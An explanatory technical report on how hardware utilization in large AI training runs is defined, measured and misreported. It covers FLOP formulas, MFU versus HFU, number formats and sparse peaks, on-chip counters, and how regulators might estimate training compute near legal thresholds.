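# Hardware utilization and achieved FLOP in large-scale AI training runs

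## What separates a chip's rated speed from the computing that trains a model?

In AI training, hardware utilization is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that goes into the training itself. It is usually well under half. Chips lose the rest in ways such as waiting for data, waiting for one another, or sitting idle after a fault. For developers, the gap matters mostly because it raises costs, since a run at 20% of rated speed needs twice the chip-hours of the same run at 40%. For regulators and researchers outside the company, utilization is an unknown that complicates any estimate of how much computing went into a model.

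### Operations, chips and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A training run's total computing is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s. The common spelling "FLOPS" causes confusion because it can mean either. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research organisation's guide to filling in its database of AI models, follows this convention because chipmakers use it in their ratings.

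Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are processors built for matrix arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying large ones accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a modern model. NVIDIA's chips have dedicated circuits for this multiplication, called Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third in a single instruction.

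A chip's rated speed, or peak throughput, is the number of processing blocks multiplied by the operations each can perform per clock cycle and by the maximum clock speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate it for NVIDIA's H100 in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The H100 has 132 blocks, each capable of 4,096 operations per cycle at 16-bit precision, and its Tensor Cores run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. The product is 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's published figure. The calculation doesn't account for the memory, the network or the model. It gives the speed the chip would reach if every circuit had new numbers to work on in every cycle at the maximum clock speed.

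The 16-bit qualifier matters because a chip has a different peak speed for each number format. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Narrower numbers need less memory and less circuitry to multiply, so the same chip can process more of them per second. They are also rounded more coarsely, which can disrupt training, so developers mix formats. The AI company Reflection AI kept most of the arithmetic for its Beam model in BF16 and used 32-bit numbers where rounding errors would do harm, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

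| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP4 peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,978 | no native support |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Halving the number of bits per value usually doubles a chip's peak speed, though the last step in the table triples it. A utilization figure therefore means little without the number format of the peak it is measured against. An H100 that sustains 400 TFLOP/s is running at 40% of its BF16 peak and 20% of its FP8 peak.

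The figures in the table are "dense" peaks. NVIDIA also quotes "sparse" peaks, which apply when half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not arrange its matrices that way, so utilization should be calculated from the dense peak, but data sheets don't always make the difference obvious. NVIDIA's page for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, lists 720 petaFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) at FP8. That is 10 petaFLOP/s per chip, which NVIDIA's description of the chip gives as the sparse peak; the dense peak is 5. The rack's BF16 figure of 360 petaFLOP/s must also be divided by 72 and then halved to get the 2,500 TFLOP/s in the table. Reflection AI, which trained on these racks, instead used a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the rating of a version called Max-Q. Using 2,250 rather than 2,500 raises the calculated utilization by about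 a tenth.

### What a training step does

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Its training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large training run takes many thousands of steps. In each step's forward pass, the model processes a new batch of tokens and predicts each next token. The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. Finally, an update shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

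The cost of all this is surprisingly easy to approximate. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, and for the whole run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The update adds little computation. The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and needs more computation as the text gets longer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

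Many recent models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those active parameters belong in the formula. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Using the full number in the formula would overstate the training compute about twentyfold.

### From chips and days to training FLOP

The same total can be approached from the side of the hardware:

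training FLOP = number of chips × running time × peak throughput × whole-run utilization

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers this formula as one of two ways to estimate their training compute. The other is to count operations from the model's architecture. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single NVIDIA V100 chip, or 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format, with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and a utilization of 0.3, because the developer had disclosed neither. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At a utilization of 0.5, it would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

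Whole-run utilization is the FLOP that trained the final model divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed over the entire run. This equation is true by definition, so all the difficulty in calculating a run's utilization is in determining the inputs.

One of those difficulties is deciding which operations count. Chips often repeat part of the forward pass during the backward pass, because recomputing intermediate results takes less memory than storing them. This repeated work adds nothing to what the model learns, and the usual convention leaves it out of the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the possible discrepancy with a hypothetical data centre operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25.

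Utilization has the least public data of the four factors. Epoch AI broke down the growth in leading models' training compute, which was a little over fourfold a year. Chips became about 1.4 times faster each year, the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold, and training time grew about 1.5-fold. (The three don't multiply exactly to the total because different models lack different data.) Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend of perhaps 1.1 times a year, and it left utilization out of the analysis.

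### How the losses multiply

A training run uses less than the full rated capacity of the installed chips for three reasons. First, the operator keeps some chips as spares or gives them to other jobs. Second, the chips in the run lose time when a fault halts it, or when it resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) and has to repeat the steps since that copy. The share of time spent on steps kept in the final model is the run's goodput. Third, even while training moves forward, the chips run well below peak speed because they wait for their own memory and for results from other chips. This speed is usually measured by model FLOP utilization (MFU), the rate at which the chips do the arithmetic the model requires, as a share of their peak rate.

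Each loss applies to what the previous one left, so the remaining shares multiply. A hypothetical cluster of 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to an H100 in BF16), would perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. If 90% of the chips join the run, 85% of the time goes into training steps that are kept, and the chips average 35% of peak during those steps, then training uses about 27% of that total (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.35), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

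None of the three shares looks disastrous on its own, but together they leave only 27% of the capacity. Most of the loss comes from the slow running speed. Eliminating stoppages entirely would raise the overall figure only to 31.5%.

Whole-run utilization in this example also depends on which chips are counted. It is 0.85 × 0.35, or about 30%, for the 4,500 chips that joined the run, and 27% for all 5,000. Each percentage gives the right FLOP when applied to its own chip count, but applying 30% to all 5,000 chips gives too much.

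Beam's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, supplies real values for each link, and they are lower than the invented ones. Reflection AI assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the run and kept the other eight as warm spares, which did lower-priority work. The run used 6,144 GPUs across 96 racks, so an outside estimate based on the number of racks would give 6,912. Over 21.9 days, goodput was 77.0%. MFU averaged 18% over the steps the chips executed, measured against the BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s and counting six FLOP per active parameter per token. Multiplying goodput by MFU gives about 14% of the peak capacity of the assigned chips, or 12% of the peak capacity of all the chips installed in the racks.

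In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google (2025) break down losses in much the same way for an entire fleet, meaning all the chips an organisation runs across many jobs. They multiply three terms: how often a job has all the chips it needs, how often it makes progress once it has them, and how close it then comes to an ideal speed. This ideal is a limit for the particular program and may be lower than the chip's rated peak, so a score on Google's scale doesn't translate directly into a whole-run utilization.

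### Why outsiders need the last factor

Laws and proposed treaties mostly set their limits in FLOP. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, lists bans with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Outsiders can observe mostly hardware. Companies announce the size of their clusters, and cloud providers keep records of who rented which chips and for how long. Data sheets list a chip's peak speed, although outsiders may have to guess the number format used in training. The parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute from the model are often trade secrets. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators estimate compute from hardware. They consider utilization less sensitive than architecture or data, but accept that developers may keep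 utilization confidential too.

The outsider then has to assume a value. The European Commission assumed 50% in two worked examples in its guidelines, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. Measured values can be much lower. NVIDIA (2026) reported in December that language-model training across a fleet of its GPUs averaged 17.2% of peak Tensor Core speed, based on counters on the chips, while the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. An analyst who knew the chips and duration of the Beam run and assumed 40% would have overestimated its pretraining compute by a factor of almost three.

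Near a legal threshold, an error of that size can change which rules apply to a model. The hypothetical cluster of 5,000 chips crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its 100 days if overall utilization is above roughly 23%. The model would therefore fall under the extra duties at 27% utilization but not at 15%.

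## How is utilization defined and calculated?

Utilization is the rate at which the chips perform the model's arithmetic, divided by their peak throughput. Developers usually calculate the numerator rather than measure it, by multiplying the FLOP the model needs per token by the number of tokens it processes per second. Both the numerator and the denominator involve choices. For DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, the published data support figures from 17% to 44%, all arithmetically correct.

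### Where the six FLOP come from

A Transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying this list by matrices of parameters, which takes two FLOP per parameter. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains.

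The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because every matrix needs two calculations. One finds how the error depends on the matrix's own parameters, which the update requires. The other finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which the chip needs to continue the backward pass into the previous layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N to the forward pass's 2N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a tutorial for users of Google's JAX software, derives the total of 6N in the same way.

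Researchers often estimate training FLOP (C) as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how performance improves with model size, data and computing.

The rule can be checked on a single layer. Let h be the layer's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A standard layer has 12h² parameters, of which 4h² are in the attention mechanism and 8h² are in the feed-forward network that follows it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) itemises the operations, and per token the parameter matrices account for 8h² FLOP in attention and 16h² in the feed-forward network. The total is 24h² FLOP per token, or two for each of the 12h² parameters.

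Sources differ on which parameters belong in N. A model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table called the input embedding, without any matrix multiplication. But the output projection, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, requires one. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary embeddings out of N. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model, included the embeddings' FLOP. Reflection AI counted Beam's output projection but not its input embedding.

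Whether the parameter count N includes embeddings hardly matters for very large models, but according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring embeddings biases estimates for small ones. In a model with 8.03 billion parameters, of which 0.53 billion are embeddings, including them raises the 6N count by 7%.

### Attention and long texts

The rule leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another because no parameters take part in it. To count this work, suppose a model has L layers, each with H attention heads (separate comparisons that run side by side), and each head works with Q numbers per token. For a sequence of T tokens, comparing one token with all the others costs 2QT FLOP per head, and combining what the head finds costs another 2QT. That makes 4LHQT in the forward pass. The backward pass again costs double, so the full count is:

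FLOP per token = 6N + 12LHQT

In a standard model, H × Q equals the width h and N is about 12Lh². The attention term divided by 6N then simplifies to T/6h, so it depends on the sequence length relative to the model's width. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a width of 12,288 and trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so its attention term was just under 3% of 6N. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because they mostly studied models much wider than a twelfth of the sequence length, which is about 85 for their usual 1,024 tokens.

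Leaving attention out of the FLOP count is harder to justify for smaller models and longer texts. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the 8.03-billion-parameter model mentioned above with a length of 8,192 tokens. Attention accounts for 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion FLOP per token, or 22%.

This count overstates the work done in attention. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking, so software can skip about half of the comparisons. The developers of MaxText, an open-source program for training language models, originally counted every comparison and later halved the attention term, according to MaxText's *Performance metrics*. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this change lowers the whole count, and therefore the calculated utilization, by 11%, even though the chips run at the same speed.

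MaxText puts attention at around 10% of all FLOP for 8,000-token sequences and perhaps 90% for 128,000-token ones. Those figures can't both describe the same model. Attention FLOP per token grows in proportion to sequence length, so a model that starts at 10% would reach about 64% when sequences are 16 times longer. Even at 64%, a formula without attention would omit most of the FLOP.

Some models also use a sliding window, which limits how far back each token can attend. Once the text is longer than the window, the attention FLOP per token stops growing, so a formula that assumes full attention overstates the FLOP.

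### Active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, since the chip does no multiplication for experts that a token skips. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simple formula:

active parameters = parameters every token uses + experts chosen per token × parameters per expert

One example is a layer with 128 experts in which a small network called the router picks four for each token. Each token uses about 3% of the experts but a larger share of the whole model, because every token also uses attention, the output projection and some other parts.

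DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimate that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for every token, so it needs 2,448 billion, almost ten times as much. Six FLOP per active parameter accounts for 222 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 250 billion, and most of the remaining 28 billion is probably attention.

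If N is mistakenly set to DeepSeek's total parameter count, 671 billion, the calculation implies that its chips ran at more than six times their BF16 peak, which is impossible.

### Two kinds of utilization

Google researchers introduced MFU in 2022, in their paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. In its usual form:

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput)

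*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) expresses the same definition as a ratio of speeds. Dividing peak throughput by the FLOP per token gives the number of tokens per second that the chips could process at peak, and MFU is the observed tokens per second divided by this number. Equivalently, a training step at 25% MFU takes four times as long as it would at peak throughput.

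Most earlier reports used HFU, according to NVIDIA:

HFU = all FLOP executed per second ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput)

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) differ when a run uses activation recomputation, because only HFU includes the extra work. Activation recomputation means repeating forward-pass work during the backward pass instead of storing all the intermediate results. For a model with N parameters, repeating the entire forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token, so the chips execute about 8N instead of 6N.

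Google preferred MFU because it translates directly into training speed, as *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* explains. HFU, by contrast, can rise when a developer makes the chips do more redundant work.

In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022) trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100 chips in two ways. With full recomputation, each step took 49.05 seconds. They then spread the stored results more evenly across the chips and recomputed only a part of attention whose results take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to compute. This cut the step time to 37.83 seconds, with an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%.

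The step times imply an MFU of about 43% for the slower version. Multiplying by 8/6 to count the repeated forward pass gives an HFU of about 58%. The slower version therefore has a slightly higher HFU than the other version, even though the other version trains the same model 30% faster.

If a run repeated the whole forward pass, its MFU is 0.75 times its HFU. Google converted NVIDIA's 2021 benchmarks this way to compare them with its own. The factor is wrong for runs that recomputed only some of the results, such as PaLM.

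### PaLM step by step

PaLM trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, give the chip's BF16 peak as 275 TFLOP/s. A later summary of the paper, *PaLM* (2023), gives the training speed as 238,300 tokens per second. The calculation takes four steps:

1. All the chips together have a peak of 6,144 × 275 × 10^12 = 1.69 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
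2. Each token needs 6 × 540 × 10^9 = 3.24 × 10^12 FLOP, without the attention term.
3. At 238,300 tokens per second, the model needs 7.72 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Dividing the third result by the first gives 45.7%.

The published MFU is 46.2%. The difference is the attention term, which adds only about 1% to the count because PaLM is so large.

*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM. That is 1.25 times the MFU, so the chips executed about a quarter more operations than the model required. Repeating the whole forward pass would have added a third, which suggests that the chips recomputed roughly three quarters of it. Multiplying this HFU by Google's factor of 0.75 would give an MFU of 43%, about three points too low.

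Both percentages describe the same run at the same speed. To calculate the FLOP that trained PaLM, the right figure is 46.2%. The 57.8% figure is more relevant when estimating how heavily the chips were loaded, perhaps from their electricity use.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation can start from total chip time instead of speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. With 37 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule gives 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the chip time of 9.59 × 10^9 seconds gives an average of about 343 TFLOP/s per chip.

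The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA modified to comply with export rules. It has slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language-model training barely uses. Its BF16 peak is 989 TFLOP/s, the same as the H100's, and its FP8 peak is twice that. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore ran at 34.6% of the BF16 peak, or 17.3% of the FP8 peak.

Neither figure is clearly the better description. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in FP8 and the rest at higher precision, so neither peak is the exact limit. If 90% of the operations had been in FP8 and 10% in BF16, for example, the maximum speed would have been about 1,800 TFLOP/s and utilization about 19%. The BF16 figure is more useful for comparing DeepSeek's training speed with that of a BF16 run on similar chips. The FP8 figure is closer to the share of the available speed that DeepSeek used.

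Either percentage can be used to estimate training FLOP if it is multiplied by the peak it was calculated against. Multiplying 34.6% by the FP8 peak would double the estimate to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The way of counting attention changes the answer as well. Zhao and colleagues report both counts for DeepSeek-V3, measured on 2,048 chips:

| FLOP counted | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
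|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per active parameter | 343 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| With causal attention | 385 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| With full attention | 432 | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The first row comes from the GPU-hours in the technical report and the other two from the measured speed. The FP8 column is calculated from the same speeds. The sources agree closely, perhaps too closely for a record of a real run. DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens come to exactly 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and the speed Zhao and colleagues measured gives almost the same number. DeepSeek may have calculated the total from a typical speed and the number of tokens. If so, the total leaves out any time the chips lost to faults, and 34.6% is an MFU rather than a whole-run utilization.

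Even narrower formats, such as FP4, widen the gap between the peaks that could serve as the denominator. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports "BF16 MFU" for training in FP4, which is the model's FLOP per second divided by the chip's BF16 peak. The paper describes this as a measure of effective training speed, not of how fully the FP4 circuits were used. On a Blackwell Ultra chip, whose FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak, the figure could in principle exceed 100%.

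Listed peak throughput may also assume sparsity. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's documentation for its computing cluster, which includes H100s, says the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as large without it. Using the listed numbers therefore gives half the true utilization, which for DeepSeek-V3 would be 17.3% with the BF16 peak and 8.7% with the FP8 peak.

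The first of these errors is hard to spot because the sparse BF16 peak and the dense FP8 peak are equal apart from rounding. A reported utilization of 17% could be correct for an FP8 run or half the true value for a BF16 run.

### What a reported figure has to state

To compare two utilization figures, a reader has to know each figure's FLOP formula, whether it includes recomputation, the number format of the peak, and the averaging period. The comparison can still be wrong because software sometimes miscounts.

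The formula should also specify which parts of the system count as the model. *Innata-0* (2026) describes a text-to-video model whose training also used a frozen network to compress the video. Training didn't change this network's parameters, so it needed only a forward pass. Over 677 updates, which took almost ten hours, MFU was 25.28% for the main model alone and 31.04% with the frozen network included. Both figures exclude recomputation and use the same BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The higher figure is reasonable for measuring how well the chips did all the required work, but an outsider who multiplied it by the chips' peak and running time would overestimate the FLOP spent on training the main model by 23%.

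The averaging period can differ even within one benchmark. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), which compares systems for running language models, calculates utilization from recordings of the chips' activity. For TPU recordings, its software divides the model's FLOP by only the time spent running the operations that contain those FLOP. This excludes time the chips spent only waiting, so the result can be well above an MFU calculated over whole training steps.

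Reflection AI gives all this information for Beam. It reports average utilization of 18% over the steps that the chips executed in pretraining, and 21% during steady running. The average is lower because the run was slow to return to full speed after each restart. Neither figure covers the time when training had stopped, which goodput accounts for.

A later phase of Beam's training used texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and its median MFU was 13.7%. Some of the drop from 21% may come from the formula, because Reflection AI leaves attention out of its FLOP count. This made a difference of only about 2% in pretraining, where tokens could attend only to others in the same document. With longer texts, the chips probably spent more of their time on attention, which the formula would show as lower utilization.

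## How is utilization measured, and how often are reported figures wrong?

Training software calculates MFU with a formula that can be wrong. Of 608 training jobs run by an NVIDIA research group, 82 had an incorrect MFU because the software miscounted the FLOP. NVIDIA found the errors by comparing the software's figures with readings from counters on the chips. Both measures differ from the "GPU utilization" that standard monitoring tools display, which can be close to 100% while the chip does very little arithmetic.

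### What "GPU utilization" means

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sampling period (at most one second) during which at least one kernel was running on the chip. A kernel is a small program for a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The percentage doesn't depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses, so a kernel that occupies one of an H100's 132 processing blocks counts as much as one that occupies all of them.

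In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained language models on single chips of six types, with batches of 1 to 128 texts. With one text per batch, MFU was about 1%, but GPU utilization on the NVIDIA chips was 40–55%. As the batches grew, GPU utilization levelled off near 90%, well before MFU reached its highest values of 28–44%. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilization was 100% at every batch size, because AMD's tool takes it from a counter that registers only whether the chip is active.

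GPU utilization is also easy to inflate. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, a post by the AI research institute Ai2, retells an anecdote from 2011 about a search company that gave teams dedicated machines only if they guaranteed high utilization. Some users responded by adding infinite loops to their code. A kernel that looped forever would likewise raise a GPU's utilization to 100%.

### Utilization from counters on the chip

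In their May 2026 paper, Pedersen and colleagues combine two readings that NVIDIA's data-centre chips already provide. One is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions. The other is the clock speed, which the chip lowers to limit heat and power use. The paper calls the result Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), and NVIDIA renamed it Tensor FLOP Utilization (TFU) in a December post:

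OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose an H100's Tensor Cores are busy in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1,464 MHz. Their maximum clock speed for BF16 is 1,830 MHz, so OFU is 0.5 × (1,464 / 1,830), or 40%. Other circuits on the chip can run at up to 1,980 MHz, and mistakenly dividing by that number would make the result about 8% too low.

The calculation needs no information about the model because the Tensor Cores perform a fixed number of operations in each busy cycle. It doesn't need the number format either. The cores perform twice as many operations per busy cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but the FP8 peak is also twice as high, so the percentage is the same.

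| Reading | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization | At least one kernel was always running |
| SM activity | Every processing block always had work assigned, even if it was waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | The Tensor Cores were busy in every clock cycle |
| OFU or TFU | The Tensor Cores were busy in every cycle, at their maximum clock speed |
| MFU | The model's required arithmetic ran at the chip's peak speed |

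OFU still differs from MFU in several ways. It includes recomputation, so it is closer to HFU. It also includes padding, the zeros that software adds to fit matrices to the chip's fixed block sizes. It leaves out arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, but this hardly affects the FLOP count. In training BERT, an older language model, matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the FLOP, according to NVIDIA, but only 61% of the running time. A low OFU could therefore mean that the chip was busy with other operations, waiting for data or idle.

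Recomputation had a large effect in one of NVIDIA's examples, an image and video model with 8 billion parameters trained on 256 GB200 chips. The software reported an MFU of 26%, while OFU was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the gap to the software's FLOP formula, which omitted the repeated forward pass. Adding it raised the software's figure to 33%. But recomputation counts only towards HFU, so 26% was the correct MFU. Estimating the model's training FLOP from the OFU would give a number about 30% too high.

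### How closely the two measures agree

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications, for which they could calculate the required FLOP exactly. OFU was typically one or two percentage points above the true utilization because of padding. With a correction for padding, at least 95% of the results were within two points of the true value for every chip and number format they tested. That correction requires knowing the operations each multiplication actually executed, which OFU's two counters don't record.

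MFU and OFU agreed less well on real training jobs. The 608 jobs ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s over two weeks in 2025. MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%, but the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. Their linear correlation was 0.53, rising to 0.78 after the researchers removed the 82 jobs with known FLOP errors. The paper's abstract gives 0.78 for all 608 jobs, but it applies only to the remaining 526.

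Even among those 526, OFU and MFU differed by more than ten points in about one job in six. Pedersen and colleagues say the large differences they investigated consistently came from wrong FLOP formulas. The paper doesn't explain the remaining differences, which may have the same cause. The two measures agreed more closely in large jobs, differing by less than five points on average in every group of jobs on 768 or more chips.

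In a second comparison, the correlation was 0.977 across 174 jobs. All of the jobs belonged to one pretraining effort on 6,144 GB200s, so the result shows that OFU can track changes within a single project, but it is weaker evidence that OFU can rank very different models. The correlation was only 0.718 when the researchers compared individual moments instead of job averages.

This project mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4, so the researchers calculated MFU against a blended peak, weighted by the FLOP executed in each format. During some debugging periods, they used only BF16. Both MFU and OFU rose because the BF16 peak is lower, even though the chips performed about as many FLOP per second as before and training was no faster.

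### Two faulty FLOP formulas

The largest known error affected jobs on 288 GPUs that trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model resembling DeepSeek's designs. The model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The training software, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, calculated the experts' FLOP as if they worked on all 2,048, which inflated the total about threefold. One of these jobs had a reported MFU of 54.27%, apparently among the best in the fleet, but an OFU of 25.58%.

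With the corrected formula, the job's MFU was 18.45%. The OFU, which had revealed the error, was still 39% higher than the corrected MFU. Recomputation or padding might explain the remaining gap, but the paper doesn't give a cause. An estimate of training FLOP based on the original MFU would have been almost three times too high.

The other error affected models that combine several kinds of layers, including Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The software counted every layer as standard attention followed by a dense feed-forward network. One job's reported MFU was 24.51%, while its OFU was 15.56%. With a new formula, later runs of a similar model had an MFU of about 18% and an OFU of 18.5–18.7%.

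The 82 affected jobs make up 13.5% of the sample. This rate can't be generalized to the industry because all the jobs came from one research group and used the same software, and a single mistake in that software can affect dozens of jobs. The rate is probably lower for standard dense models, whose formula many people have checked, and higher for new architectures.

CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a cloud provider's guide for its customers, recommends trusting the training software's MFU over a hand calculation. That would have been bad advice for NVIDIA's 288-GPU jobs. The guide also suggests checking that MFU doesn't exceed tensor activity. A reported MFU of 54% fails this check if the Tensor Cores were busy much less than 54% of the time. The check works only if MFU is calculated from the peak for the number format the chips used. An FP8 run's MFU can exceed its tensor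 activity without any miscounting if it is calculated from the BF16 peak.

### NVIDIA's fleet averages

NVIDIA developed OFU after reviewing the efficiency of several large internal clusters. Over two weeks, training MFU averaged about 20%, well below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU at the time, leaving the other 80% of GPU-hours unmeasured.

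The 17.2% average for language-model training comes from counter readings over 54.8 million GPU-hours, about 20 times what DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3. The 17.2% figure and the 30–40% for the best-tuned runs appear in a summary of the December post, and NVIDIA labels that summary as AI-generated. Both figures are less certain than the May paper's results because the paper doesn't include them.

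The 20% and 17.2% averages use different measures and may cover different jobs, so they don't show that efficiency fell. Counters in effect measure FP8 work against the FP8 peak, so some of the jobs behind the 17.2% may have trained faster than a reader would infer by assuming the BF16 peak.

Some of the waste has simple causes. Researchers training a robotics model on 256 H100s noticed that OFU was lower than they expected. A debugging option left switched on was adding checks to every exchange of data between chips, and removing it raised OFU 2.5-fold. The researchers could detect the problem from the counters, but they needed a detailed recording of the job's activity to find the cause.

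### What an inspector could learn

An inspector with reliable readings from every chip could estimate the total arithmetic a cluster performed without knowing anything about the models. If the earlier hypothetical cluster of 5,000 chips, each with a BF16 peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, averaged an OFU of 20% over 100 days, it would have performed 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP if all the work was in BF16, or 1.7 × 10^25 if it was all in FP8. The same OFU reading could therefore correspond to a total below or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Some NVIDIA chips have separate counters for different types of tensor operation, which might help the inspector determine the format.

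Part of this total may be recomputation (about a quarter, if every step repeated the whole forward pass), and the counters don't show how much. The total also includes any abandoned experiments, steps repeated after a failure and answers generated for customers. It is more useful as an upper limit on the FLOP one model could have received from these chips than as an estimate. Even this limit can be too low for the model's whole training if that training started elsewhere. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 proposal for monitoring built into AI hardware, warns that a developer could bring in results from an earlier workload as "external data" and leave out the FLOP used to produce them.

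Dividing the total among jobs requires other records. NVIDIA combined counter readings with data from its job scheduler to find which workloads were wasting GPU time. An inspector without the scheduler's records would have to rely on the operator's account, which might be false. The hardware-monitoring proposal gives the example of a developer who declares 80% of a data centre's computing as inference (running finished models) when the whole facility is training a model.

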